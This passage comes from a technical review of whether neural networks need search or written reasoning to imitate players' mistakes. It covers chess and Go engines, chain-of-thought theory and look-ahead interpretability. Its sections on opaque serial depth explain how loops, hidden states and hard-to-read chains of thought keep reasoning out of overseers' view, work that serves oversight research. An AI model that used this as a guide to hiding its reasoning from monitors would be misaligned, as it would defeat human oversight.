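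| Another move | Refuted | 1,673 | −3.8% |
| Another move | Sound | 23,456 | −4.2% |

Stockfish's scores improved predictions of strong players' moves when the players found the best move, and slightly worsened them when they didn't. This is partly because raising the probability of Stockfish's choice lowers the probability of every other move. But if the scores had also helped identify the positions where a player would miss the best move, predictions could have improved in both cases.

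The table doesn't show that search is useless for predicting errors. Many of the "other" moves are nearly as good as Stockfish's choice, so they aren't errors. Stockfish also searches much better than the players do, so its scores can show that a move loses but not whether a person would notice. A test of replayed search would need a search with the players' own limits. A stronger engine added little. When Carlson used scores from a much deeper search, the improvement over Maia-3 stayed the same for players rated 2800 to 3000 and grew by 1.9 percentage points for players rated above 3000.

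It is less clear whether search would help predict weaker players. In a parallel experiment in Go, search scores made almost no difference for strong amateurs but reduced log loss by about 2% for professionals. In chess, Carlson computed no engine scores for fast games below 2800, so Matilda's tiny gains in those games can't be used to judge the value of search.

### Weak and strong play in the same network

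Replaying a weak search takes less computation than replaying a strong one, but a network that imitates players of all ratings doesn't necessarily do less computation when it imitates weak ones. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders when its rating input is low and finds the best move when the input is high. They trained simple classifiers to detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, from the network's internal activations. The classifiers were correct about 96% of the time, and their accuracy hardly changed with the rating input.

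The researchers then retrained only the last layer, which turns the network's internal numbers into moves. For ratings below 1200, the network chose the best move in 82.8% of positions, up from 14.4%. The share was still 80.0% when they trained the new layer only on the internal numbers at the highest rating. Much of the information needed for the best move was therefore present when the network predicted a blunder.

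However, Jiao and colleagues trained a separate last layer for each concept and tested it on positions where that concept mattered. Choosing the right layer gives the network a hint about what to look for, and these layers mostly did worse than the original on positions where their concept didn't matter. The concepts also describe the current board rather than future moves, so the experiment doesn't show that the network looks ahead in the same way at every rating.

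Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, switched off the attention heads of an eight-layer Maia-3 one at a time and measured how much each affected the score of a given move. As the rating input rose from 700 to 2500, the average layer of these effects moved slightly deeper, by 0.5 to 0.9 layers for forks, which attack two pieces at once, and by 0.2 to 0.3 layers for blunders.

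Early layers therefore matter relatively more when the network imitates weak players, but the shift doesn't seem to reflect longer calculation. The shift was no larger for puzzles with a checkmate in three moves than for puzzles with a checkmate in one. The network runs every layer at every rating, and training doesn't reward it for using fewer, so these experiments can't determine how small a network could be if it had to imitate only weak players.

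### What would show that errors need search?

Maia-3 matches 57.1% of moves, but even a perfect model would miss some, because players with the same rating choose different moves in the same position. If they choose among three moves with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, a perfect model matches only half of their moves. Most positions occur only once in the data, so nobody knows how much of Maia-3's error comes from this variation. In fast games by players rated above 3000, Matilda matched 66.1% of moves and Maia-3 only 60.1%, so at least some of Maia-3's error in those games was avoidable.

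Overall match rates also count errors and good moves together. The original Maia project treated predicting human error as a separate task, and *Maia-2* reports accuracy by how much each move reduced the player's chances of winning. Allie's rating against human opponents is a weaker test because it measures only overall playing strength.

A chess program would make a better test subject than a person. Researchers could run it thousands of times on the same position, with a fixed budget and a new random seed each time, to measure its output distribution and the lowest possible log loss. They could then train networks of fixed depth to imitate it and measure their excess loss on new positions where the program usually makes mistakes.

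Three results together would suggest that an imitator must replay the search to reproduce the program's errors. The imitator's excess loss on positions where the program errs would stay well above zero, however wide the network and however much data it received. That loss would rise with the program's budget and the length of its chains of dependent calculations. It would also disappear once the imitator could take about as many serial steps as the program. Without this last result, the loss could come from a failure of training, as in the four-cup game, where networks missed a shortcut that exists.

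The opposite result would be that a fixed-depth network's excess loss on the program's errors falls to nearly zero and stays there as the budget grows. That would show that there is a shortcut for predicting the errors, at least for that program and those positions.

The comparison has to be less exact for people. Researchers could fit a search with a limited budget to each player and check whether it predicts particular blunders better than the best network without search. If the search kept its advantage as the networks grew, replaying it would provide information that the networks couldn't learn. If the advantage vanished, people's mistakes would be predictable from patterns on the board, even if they made them while calculating.

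## What do written intermediate steps add?

A language model can take more serial steps than it has layers by writing down intermediate results and reading them back. Each forward pass writes one token, and the next pass can start from a result that the previous pass reached only at its last layer. With enough tokens, the model can run the search itself and reproduce its mistakes, so it no longer needs a shortcut.

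### Three steps of a small machine

A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, has a head that moves along a row of cells and reads and writes one symbol at a time. Suppose a machine follows two rules. If its head is on a 1, it writes 0 and moves right, and if its head is on a 0, it writes 1 and moves left. Cell 1 contains a 1, cell 2 contains a 0, and the head starts on cell 1. In three steps, the cells change from 10 to 00, then to 01, then to 11.

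A transformer can simulate a Turing machine by writing one token per step, which records the new symbol and the direction of the move. It can't change the prompt, so it has to compute the contents of the current cell on each pass.

| Pass | Tokens written so far | Cell under the head | Symbol in that cell | New token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 1 | 1, from the prompt | 0, right |
| 2 | "0, right" | 2 | 0, from the prompt | 1, left |
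| 3 | "0, right" and "1, left" | 1 | 0, from the first token | 1, left |

In the third pass, the moves right and left cancel, so the head is back on cell 1. The prompt has a 1 there, but the first token shows that the machine has since replaced it with a 0.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that a transformer can simulate any Turing machine in this way, with one token per step. If the machine has several internal states, the token also records the state. In each pass, attention adds up the moves to locate the machine's head, then finds the latest token written for that cell. A feed-forward step then looks up the rule to apply.

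One difficulty is that attention computes averages, not sums. A total of 3 comes out as 3/10 after ten tokens and as 3/20 after twenty, so the network can't compare the two directly. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this with layer normalization, an operation in most transformers that rescales a list of numbers to a standard length. If the total is $x$ after $i$ tokens, the network forms four numbers and rescales them:

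$$\frac{(x/i,\;1/i,\;-x/i,\;-1/i)}{\text{length of this list}}=\frac{(x,\;1,\;-x,\;-1)}{\sqrt{2x^2+2}}$$

The $i$ cancels. The dot product of two such lists is 1 when the totals are equal and less than 1 otherwise, so attention can pick out the tokens that belong to the same cell.

All three passes have the same depth, but each pass after the first depends on the token produced by the one before it, so the longest chain of dependent operations is three passes long. Every further token adds another pass to the chain.

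*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to circuits. Its transformer writes the output of one gate per token. The numbers that mark each position also encode which earlier gates the network should read. With $T$ tokens, the transformer can evaluate any circuit of $T$ two-input gates, however deep, even if it stores each number in a constant number of bits. The construction needs a different network for each input length, whereas Merrill and Sabharwal's network works for every length.

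### How many tokens are enough?

The gain depends on how fast the number of tokens grows with the length $n$ of the problem.

| Tokens | What a transformer can then do | Limit on what it can do |
|---|---|---|
| About $\log n$ | No known example of a useful gain | Still a shallow circuit |
| About $n$ | Play the cup game; run any Turing machine that takes about $n$ steps | Problems solvable in about $n^2$ steps |
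| About $n^2$ | Decide whether arrows connect two vertices of a graph | Problems solvable in about $n^4$ steps |
| Any fixed power of $n$ | Solve every problem in P | Only problems in P |

The exact match with P holds for an idealized transformer whose attention averages over the top-scoring positions and whose layer normalization is slightly more flexible than usual.

A chain of about $\log n$ tokens adds little because there are so few possible chains. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, there are $V^{\log_2 n}=n^{\log_2 V}$ of them. A shallow circuit of polynomial size can check all of these in parallel, testing at every token whether the network would have written it, and keep the one chain that passes. The polynomial can be enormous, however. With a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens there are $n^{18}$ chains, so this argument is a poor guide to what twenty tokens can do in a real model.

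*A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2025) extends the argument to chains of $(\log n)^k$ tokens, which circuits of depth about $(\log n)^{k-1}$ can replace. If NC differs from P, no such chain is long enough to solve a P-complete problem, such as predicting which exams the secretary's greedy method picks.

Good lower bounds for particular problems are scarce. A lower bound for parity follows from the same counting of chains. A chain of $T$ tokens becomes a constant-depth circuit whose size is $V^T$ times a polynomial. Johan Håstad proved in 1986 that AC0 circuits of depth $d$ need roughly $2^{n^{1/(d-1)}}$ gates to compute parity, so a transformer whose precision limits it to AC0 needs at least about $n^{1/(d-1)}$ tokens. This bound is weak for deep networks. At depth 101 and a million bits, ignoring constants, it is between one and two tokens,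 whereas the obvious method writes a million. Kolaitis and Sengupta point to a 2025 paper by Amiri Bavandpour and coauthors with lower bounds for several natural algorithmic problems, but these apply to hard attention, which deployed models don't use.

Running time sets another limit. Each pass uses all earlier tokens, so a Turing machine can simulate $T$ tokens on a problem of length $n$ in about $(n+T)^2$ steps. A problem that takes every Turing machine at least $n^4$ steps therefore needs about $n^2$ tokens. For most search problems, nobody can prove that no faster method exists.

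The square also allows chains shorter than the search. In the restricted cup game, a wide enough network can combine $\log_2 n$ shuffles in one pass, using a lookup table with $60^{\log_2 n}\approx n^{5.9}$ rows. The chain then needs about $n/\log_2 n$ tokens instead of $n$.

Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) proved in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* that allowing longer chains always lets transformers solve some additional problems. For any reasonable function $r(n)\ge n$ and any $\varepsilon>0$, transformers with about $r^{1+\varepsilon}$ tokens can solve problems that transformers with about $r$ tokens can't. The theorem doesn't depend on a conjecture. The simulations between transformers and Turing machines, together with the classical theorem that Turing machines can solve more problems when given more time, already show that $r^9$ tokens solve more problems than $r$ tokens.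 Le and colleagues reduce the exponent from 9 to $1+\varepsilon$ by padding the input with blanks.

Suppose, for contradiction, that transformers could solve the same problems with $n$ tokens as with $n^{1.5}$, where $n$ is the input length. If a transformer can solve some problem with $n^2$ tokens, an instance of length 1,000 takes a million. We can pad this instance with 10,000 blanks. A million is $10{,}000^{1.5}$, so by assumption about 10,000 tokens would be enough for the padded instance. The model can write the blanks itself, which brings the total to about 20,000 tokens, fewer than $1{,}000^{1.5}\approx 31{,}600$. Chains of $n^2$ tokens could then solve nothing that chains of $n^{1.5}$ tokens could not. Repeating the argument raises the exponent until the result contradicts the separation between $r$ and $r^9$. The proof does not identify a natural problem that needs the extra tokens.

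### Running a randomized search

Those results are about yes-or-no questions, but an imitator has to reproduce a distribution. In *On the Representational Capacity of Neural Language Models with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Nowak, Svete and colleagues (2024) compared language models with probabilistic Turing machines, which choose each step at random with fixed probabilities. They proved that transformers with a chain of thought can represent the same distributions over texts as these machines, provided that a simple program deletes the intermediate tokens afterwards.

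The probability of an answer $y$ to a problem $x$ is then a sum over all the chains $c$ that could come before it:

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_c p(c\mid x)\;p(y\mid x,c)$$

In the small game with a budget of 4, the model could write the four scores the search happens to find and then name a move. For each score, it gives probability 1/2 to each of the two possible values. The last pass compares the four scores and picks the move with the highest, or splits its probability evenly if two moves tie. After the chain 9, 4, 7, 2, it returns a, and after 1, 4, 7, 3, it returns c.

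There are 16 equally likely chains. Eight begin with a 9 and lead to move a. Of the others, two lead to b, four lead to c, and two produce a tie between b and c. Move b therefore has probability

$$\tfrac{2}{16}+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac{2}{16}=\tfrac{3}{16}$$

just as in the original search. The model never computes the number 3/16. It only has to toss a coin at each step and compare the results, whereas stating the probability in a single pass would require it to add up all the chains.

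The written scores also keep a record of the coin tosses, which later passes would otherwise lose.

The same method works for any search that a computer can run. With enough tokens, a model can write down each step, make each random choice as it comes up, stop when the budget runs out and return the best answer so far. It takes the poisoned pawn as often as the original program does, because it performs the same calculations. Imitating the search's errors this way doesn't require knowing why they occur. The chain does have to be about as long as the search, counted in Turing machine steps.

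The match is exact only under idealized conditions. Nowak and colleagues replace softmax with a function that can return zero, and their transformer's precision grows logarithmically with the number of steps. With ordinary softmax and fixed precision, the probabilities would be slightly off, and very long searches would fail.

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov et al., 2026) argues that search requires a model to choose its next step and its stopping point based on what it has found, and that a single pass can do neither for an unlimited number of steps. A circuit can handle stopping by marking an answer as final and copying it unchanged through the remaining layers. The obstacle is depth, because a single pass can't complete a search that needs more sequential steps than its layers can carry out. The paper is right that a chain with a fixed number of tokens eventually runs into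 the same limit.

### Can training find these chains?

The theorems so far show only that suitable weights exist. Li and colleagues trained small transformers on the cup game and three other tasks to test whether reading the steps back helps in practice. Some models predicted every partial result but never received their predictions as input. Others wrote the partial results and read them back. Both groups trained on the same labels, so the labels can't explain a difference between them. In the cup game, only the models that read their results back did well. The others mostly stayed near 20% accuracy, the same as guessing one of five numbers.

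*Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* proves that gradient descent, the standard training method, can find such a solution for a one-layer transformer. If the model writes the full arrangement after every shuffle, it can handle lists far longer than those it trained on, but if it writes only the position of one ball, the improvement is limited to a constant factor. This is because many different shuffles move a ball from place 2 to place 4, so the model's attention is partly spread over them instead of focusing on the shuffle that matters. Training the model repeatedly on its own longer chains overcomes this limit, because each round doubles the length it can handle.

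### Loops, hidden reasoning and filler

A model can also gain depth without writing anything. A looped transformer sends its output through the same layers again. In continuous hidden reasoning, the model uses its last list of internal numbers as its next input, without turning it into a token.

Both methods can compute many results in each round, whereas a chain of thought records one result at a time. Xu and Sato show that the number of tokens a chain needs grows in proportion to the size of the circuit it simulates, and the number of loops in proportion to the circuit's depth. The full search in the small game makes seven comparisons at a depth of three, so it takes seven tokens or three loops. For a thousand shuffles in the cup game, ten loops can replace a chain of up to a thousand tokens.

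By the general theorem, looped and continuous models with logarithmic precision and $(\log n)^k$ rounds can solve exactly the problems that threshold circuits of depth about $(\log n)^k$ solve, while a chain of thought of the same length stays within depth $(\log n)^{k-1}$. The comparison counts rounds and lets the network grow wide enough to hold the value of every gate. Each loop recomputes the whole text, whereas a model that writes tokens can reuse stored results, but Xu and Sato argue that the waiting times are similar because loops make better use of parallel hardware.

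Chains of thought have an advantage when random choices matter. *To CoT or To Loop?* (2025) proves that a model with a random chain of thought can approximate the answer to a certain counting problem in polynomial time, while no deterministic looped transformer can do so in polynomially many loops. Xu and Sato derive a similar separation for sampling. The counting result assumes that some counting problems have an efficient randomized approximation but no efficient deterministic one. Many theorists expect the opposite, because they think deterministic algorithms can replace randomized ones with only modestly more computation. The comparison also allows only the chain-of-thought model to make random choices. A looped model given random bits with the problem could run a randomized search too.

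Filler tokens, such as a row of dots, add width without depth. Because no dot depends on the result of an earlier pass, a single pass could process all the dots in parallel, as if they were part of the prompt. Li and colleagues use this to explain why, in an earlier experiment, a model that wrote dots instead of reasoning did no better than one that answered immediately. The filler experiments by He and colleagues fit the same explanation. Dots can still provide working space for a wide, shallow computation, as blank tokens do in the looped construction for graph reachability.

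A diffusion model gains depth each time it revises its block of text, because each revision is another forward pass that builds on the previous one.

### Opaque serial depth

Loops and hidden reasoning make oversight harder because a reader can't see the intermediate steps. In March 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed opaque serial depth as a measure of how much serial computation a model can do out of sight. It is the length of the longest chain of operations that doesn't pass through a point people can interpret. Whoever applies the measure has to decide which points count as interpretable, and for ordinary language models they are the tokens. The definition measures the computation between these points by the depth of the shallowest polynomial-size circuit that computes the same function.

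Finding that circuit is usually infeasible, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate an upper bound from the operations the network performs. Multiplying two numbers counts as one level, and so does applying a function to a single number. Adding $k$ numbers takes $\lceil\log_2 k\rceil$ levels, because the numbers can be added in pairs.

An example network has one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each hidden unit replaces its result with zero if it is negative.

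| Part of the network | Multiply | Add | Replace negatives | Levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

The bound for the whole network is 9. The same calculation gives $11{,}322+20\log_2 T$ for Gemma 3 27B, one of Google's open-weight models, on a text of $T$ tokens, or 11,662 at the maximum length. The smallest model in the comparison, with 1 billion parameters, has a bound of 4,490. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a program that does the calculation in seconds, but its bounds are about 28% higher because it misses some ways of merging operations.

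The bound grows very differently for other designs. Here $L$ is the number of layers, $D$ is the number of internal values per token, and constant factors are omitted.

| Design | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Transformer that reasons in written tokens | $L(\log T+\log D)$ |
| Network with recurrent layers, which carry a hidden memory from token to token | $(L+T)\log D$ |
| Transformer with $K$ steps of continuous hidden reasoning | $KL(\log T+\log D)$ |
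| Model with unreadable memory that persists between conversations | No limit in terms of $L$, $T$ and $D$ |

For diffusion models, the result depends on whether people can interpret the states between revisions. Engels and colleagues ran the program on DiffusionGemma and the matching autoregressive model, Gemma 4 26B A4B, for a context of 256,000 tokens.

| Model | Upper bound on opaque serial depth |
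|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 21,235 |
| DiffusionGemma, if the intermediate states count as interpretable | 23,571 |
| DiffusionGemma, if they don't | 608,016 |

The largest figure assumes the maximum number of revisions, and in ordinary use it would be about a third as large. The argument for the lower figure is that the more probable tokens in the intermediate states are mostly guesses at the final text, at the same or a nearby position. Engels and colleagues warn that a different design, or heavy training on outcomes alone, could make such states much harder to interpret.

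### A standard for developers

*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, September 2026) proposed a more specific rule for deciding what counts as interpretable. Before any later training, the model must have learned to produce human-understandable material, such as text, code or images, at the point being judged. Developers must not have added outputs that humans can't understand, or changed the model so that it treats the tokens as a code for something else, such as its own internal numbers.

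Under this rule, a developer can work out the depth before training begins, from the design and the training plan. For a standard transformer with hidden width $d$ and a text of $S$ tokens, the depth is roughly

$$L\,\big(4\lceil\log_2 d\rceil+\lceil\log_2 S\rceil+17\big)$$

A model with 100 layers, a width of 8,192 and a context of 262,144 tokens has a depth of about 8,700. Doubling the context length adds only 100 to this depth, but running the layers twice doubles it. Any number of written notes or written messages between agents adds nothing to the depth. If agents exchange hidden states instead, the total depth is the sum of the depths along the longest chain of exchanges.

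Sheffield and colleagues found that depth has grown slowly in open-weight models that reason in text, and that none has a depth above 17,000. That figure isn't comparable with the 21,235 for Gemma 4, because the two methods allow different gates and simplify the circuits to different degrees. For models with secret designs, Sheffield and colleagues recommend reporting depth as a multiple of a public model's depth, with both calculated the same way.

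OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the depth of the company's current models, including GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Astra's chain of thought is substantially harder to monitor than those of earlier OpenAI models. Sheffield and colleagues think greater depth may have contributed, but they consider the cause unclear.

The rule deliberately counts the tokens in a model's chain of thought as interpretable, even if training gradually turns them into gibberish. A low depth therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone can follow the reasoning.

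### Depth available and depth used

These figures are upper bounds, and a model may use much less depth. Most of the levels come from adding up long lists of numbers, which isn't the same as taking steps in a search. If each search step takes one layer, the 100-layer model with a depth of 8,700 can take at most 100 steps between tokens. Training may also fail to find a computation that the network could perform, as in the four-cup game.

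The bounds can also mislead in comparisons between models. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated a depth of 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, and suggested that such designs are probably shallower than ordinary ones. But Gemma 4 26B A4B, also a mixture of experts, has a bound of 21,235, while the larger Gemma 4 31B has a bound of 13,750. The difference may come partly from how the program counts operations. Sheffield and colleagues found a similar problem with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose high depth comes from long sequences of operations that each take very little compute. They regard this as a flaw in their definition.

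A bound is therefore most useful for showing what a model can't do. If predicting a search takes at least a million dependent operations by any feasible method, a model limited to 21,235 between two tokens can't make the prediction in that interval. If it takes 5,000, the model may have enough depth, but only tests of the trained network can show whether it uses that depth to search.

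## How closely do trained networks match the searches they learn from?

Many game programs train a neural network on the results of a search, and the network can then play without searching. Comparing the network's play with the search's shows how much of the search a forward pass can replace. In chess and Go, the network alone plays well but much worse than the search, and researchers have begun to explain some of its mistakes.

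### The same network with and without search

DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero, published in 2017, learned by playing against itself. Before each move, it ran a Monte Carlo tree search of 1,600 simulations, each exploring one line of play. At each new position in the search, its neural network estimated who would win and which moves were worth exploring. The share of simulations that began with each move gave a probability distribution over the moves. Training adjusted the network to predict this distribution, along with the winner, from the position alone. The improved network then guided the next round of searches.

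The finished program had an Elo rating of 5,185 with five seconds per move. When it played the network's most likely move without searching, its rating was 3,055. A gap of 200 points means the stronger player wins about three games in four. If the Elo formula holds over a gap of 2,130 points, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. Yet the network alone was nearly as strong as AlphaGo Fan, an earlier program rated 3,144 that searched on 176 graphics processors.

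The gap of 2,130 points exaggerates how much the network failed to learn. The searches it trained on took about 0.4 seconds each, and the rated program searched for far longer than that.

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, made the same comparison for two chess programs that train this way, AlphaZero and its open-source successor Leela Chess Zero. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) adds a small network of 6.3 million parameters, trained for two and a half days on eight graphics processors.

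| Program | Game | Network alone | With search | Search per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | Go | 3,055 | 5,185 | 5 seconds |
| AlphaZero | Chess | 1,777 | 2,470 | 400 simulations |
| Leela Chess Zero | Chess | 2,292 | 2,858 | 400 simulations |
| 6.3-million-parameter network | Chess | 1,658 | 3,251 | 100,000 simulations |

Only the AlphaZero and Leela ratings are on the same scale. The small network gains the most of the three chess programs, but it also has 250 times as many simulations as the other two.

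Each simulation can depend on the results of all earlier ones, so a search with 400 simulations may run up to 400 forward passes in sequence, while the network alone runs one. The network can also choose a move by estimating the winner after every legal move and picking the best result. This takes about 30 passes, but none depends on another, so it adds almost no serial depth. This method raises AlphaZero's rating to 1,992 and Leela's to 2,418, still well below their ratings with search.

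### Copying Stockfish

Ruoss and colleagues trained transformers on the output of a fixed teacher, the chess engine Stockfish 16, whereas in self-play the teacher changes whenever the student improves. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position, spending 50 milliseconds on each move. This produced 15.3 billion estimates for about 530 million positions, which would have taken 8,864 days to compute without parallel computing.

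The largest transformer had 16 layers and 270 million parameters. Given a position and a move, it predicted which of 128 equal ranges contained Stockfish's estimate. To play, it scored each legal move in a separate pass and chose the move with the highest expected score.

The test used 10,000 puzzles with difficulty ratings from 399 to 2867. A puzzle counted as solved only if the player found the whole winning sequence.

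| Player | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 9 million parameters | 2,025 | 88.9% |
| Transformer, 136 million parameters | 2,259 | 94.5% |
| Transformer, 270 million parameters | 2,299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds for each legal move (the teacher) | 2,711 | 99.8% |
| Stockfish, 1.5 seconds for the whole position | 2,935 | 100.0% |

The largest student is 412 points below its teacher, so it should score about 9% in games between them, counting a draw as half a win. Stockfish also did better than the student at every level of puzzle difficulty. The configuration in the last row uses about as much time per position as the teacher, but spends it all on one search and is rated 224 points above the teacher.

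Larger networks came closer to the teacher, but the gains were shrinking. Doubling the parameters from 136 million to 270 million added 40 points. Even at 40 points per doubling, closing the gap would take about ten more doublings. Ruoss and colleagues leave open whether scale alone could close it.

The largest transformer also reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. Its rating against other programs there was 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest explaining the gap by the fact that people resign lost games that a program would keep playing, that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, and that programs punish occasional tactical mistakes more severely.

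The network also had help from Stockfish in its Lichess games. Its training labels gave every forced checkmate a 100% chance of winning, so it couldn't distinguish a mate in three moves from a mate in five, and it sometimes switched between winning plans without finishing the game. When its five best moves all scored above 99% and Stockfish confirmed this, Stockfish chose among them. The switching came from how the researchers prepared the labels and doesn't show that the network had too few layers.

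A shortage of layers doesn't clearly explain the rest of the gap either. In a smaller experiment, Ruoss and colleagues varied the number of layers while keeping the parameter count fixed. Networks with 2 and 4 layers solved 54.7% and 40.5% of the puzzles, while those with 8, 16 and 32 layers solved 79.5%, 81.3% and 79.5%. Depth helped up to a point, but the deepest networks were also the narrowest, so the experiment can't show what more depth would do at full width.

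### Newer chess networks

Monroe and colleagues trained their square-by-square transformer, the design behind Maia-3, to imitate Leela's search. The training data came from self-play games in which an earlier network with 100 million parameters searched 600 positions before each move. The new network, with 191 million parameters, learned to predict what share of the search went to each move.

The new network is rated 2,374 when it chooses a move in a single pass and 2,466 when it evaluates every legal move, on a scale where Ruoss and colleagues' largest transformer is rated 2,299. The single pass takes 7.6 billion arithmetic operations, compared with 427 billion per move for the older transformer. Poor network design therefore caused much of what once looked like a limit on playing without search.

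The tournament didn't include the search that the student had learned from, so it doesn't show how much of the gap remains. Full engines are also improving. Installing the new network in Leela made the engine more than 100 points stronger at each of three time limits, which gives later networks a stronger search to learn from. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela in April 2026, both with search. These come from a different rating list, so we can't measure the gap by subtracting the networks' ratings from them.

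In early experiments, Monroe and colleagues found that students became about equally strong whether their training games came from a convolutional network or a transformer. They concluded that the strength of the search matters far more than the network that guides it.

Checkmate puzzles show more directly how performance changes with the length of the calculation. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested BT4, a 15-layer Leela network, on puzzles where the player can force mate in one to five moves.

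| Moves to checkmate | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved without search | 99.6% | 97.0% | 89.0% | 77.6% | 70.7% |

A mate in five is nine half-moves deep, counting the opponent's replies. Longer puzzles also give the network more chances to go wrong. But even if a puzzle counted as solved only when every move was right, the average accuracy per move would still fall from 99.6% for the shortest puzzles to 93.3% for the longest. Longer mates are rarer in ordinary games, and the network has therefore trained on fewer of them, so the decline doesn't by itself show a limit on depth.

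BT4 still misses about one mate in 250 that a search would find simply by trying every legal move.

### Look-ahead in a single pass

A network that plays well without search might recognize patterns on the current board or work out future moves internally. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for future moves inside a Leela network with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. They used 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker one doesn't.

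In one of these puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. The network keeps a separate list of numbers for each square. If it had worked out the checkmate, one would expect the numbers for h4 to influence its decision to move the knight, even though the rook doesn't move there until two half-moves later.

To test this, Jenner and colleagues changed a small detail of each position so that a different move became best. They ran the network on both versions, then copied the numbers for a single square from the changed version into the original run. Copying the numbers for the square of the third half-move at layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Of the 61 squares left after excluding the changed square and the squares of the first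 and third half-moves, the most influential lowered the log odds by only 0.55.

They also found an attention head in layer 12 that often carries information from the square of the third half-move back to the square of the first. Deleting that one connection lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Deleting the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect. The network has about 1.5 million such connections.

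Finally, they trained a simple classifier to identify the third half-move from the network's activations, and it was right 92% of the time. A classifier can detect information that the network never uses, so the other two experiments are better evidence that the look-ahead affects the move the network chooses.

Jenner and colleagues argue only that the network looks ahead in some positions. They chose difficult puzzles that it solved, and the selection favored sacrifices. In 83% of their puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, compared with 47% in the full collection. The effects were weaker in the remaining puzzles.

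A follow-up paper, *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025), found traces of the fifth and seventh half-moves. For the seventh, the classifier was still more accurate than one trained on a network with random weights, but it was much less accurate than for the fifth, which suggests that the network does not look much further ahead. The network relied on different attention heads for different kinds of puzzle.

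Cruz also studied 609 puzzles to see whether the network computes more than one line of play. Disrupting the squares that mattered for one line often made the network switch to the other, as one would expect if it had computed both.

Lin and colleagues traced the computations behind several candidate moves in BT4 and found that they run largely in parallel, which suits a network with many units and few layers. The search that supplied the training data instead examines hundreds of positions in sequence, using each result to choose the next one. These experiments suggest that the network learned a shorter calculation that often leads to the same move, and none of them shows a network repeating the search's sequence.

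Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, cite two studies that found planning outside chess, in networks that play the box-pushing puzzle game Sokoban, and report that the planning circuits affected the networks' moves.

### Solutions that the last layer discards

A network that looks ahead won't necessarily play the move it finds. Sandmann and colleagues applied the output stage of a Leela network to the results of its earlier layers, which shows what move the network would choose if it stopped there. The network's rating was 1,117 without its last three layers, 1,670 with only the last layer removed, and 2,268 with all its layers.

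The last layer makes the network much stronger overall, but it also replaces some correct answers with wrong ones. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 difficult puzzles in which an earlier layer preferred the right move and the complete network preferred another. In 87.3% of them, the solution involved a sacrifice. The complete network instead chose a quiet move, one that neither captures nor gives check, in 68.3% of cases.

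Sandmann and colleagues repeated Jenner and colleagues' experiments on these puzzles and found that the network still looked ahead. It represented future moves, and these influenced the probability of the right answer, though somewhat less than in puzzles the network solves. In 97% of cases, the part of the network that predicts the winner also rated the position after the correct move higher than the position after the move the network chose.

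The later layers seem to give too much weight to safety. Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the internal values near the end of the network so that it put less weight on the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had got wrong in this way. Its accuracy on a general set of 10,000 puzzles rose from 88.6% to 92.4%, although it failed some puzzles it had solved before.

Sandmann and colleagues also compared the network directly with the search it learns from. They ran the search from Leela's self-play training on every discarded puzzle and recorded the share of simulations each move received, which is what the network learns to predict. On average, 93.1% of the simulations went to the correct move. On each of these puzzles the network preferred a different move, so it gave the correct one a probability of at most 50%. The average total variation distance between the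 network and its training target on these puzzles is therefore at least 0.43, and the average excess log loss is at least 0.44 nats.

These figures describe puzzles that the researchers selected because the network fails on them, so it may do much better on typical positions. Positions like these puzzles probably never appeared in training. The failures aren't due to a lack of serial depth, because the network had already found the answer before its final layer discarded it. A preference for safe moves, which is usually sensible in ordinary games, carried over to positions where it is wrong.

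BT4 shows a similar fault in a position where White's queen can give checkmate by capturing the pawn on h7. The network gives this move a probability of 28.8%, lower than the 35.8% it gives another capture. Lin and colleagues traced this error to features that give too much weight to defending against threats around White's pawn on g2. Any search that tried the checkmate would immediately select it.

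### Language models that answer at once

For a language model, written reasoning serves as the search. Asking the model to answer immediately tests how much it can work out without that reasoning, which erasing a finished chain of thought does not.

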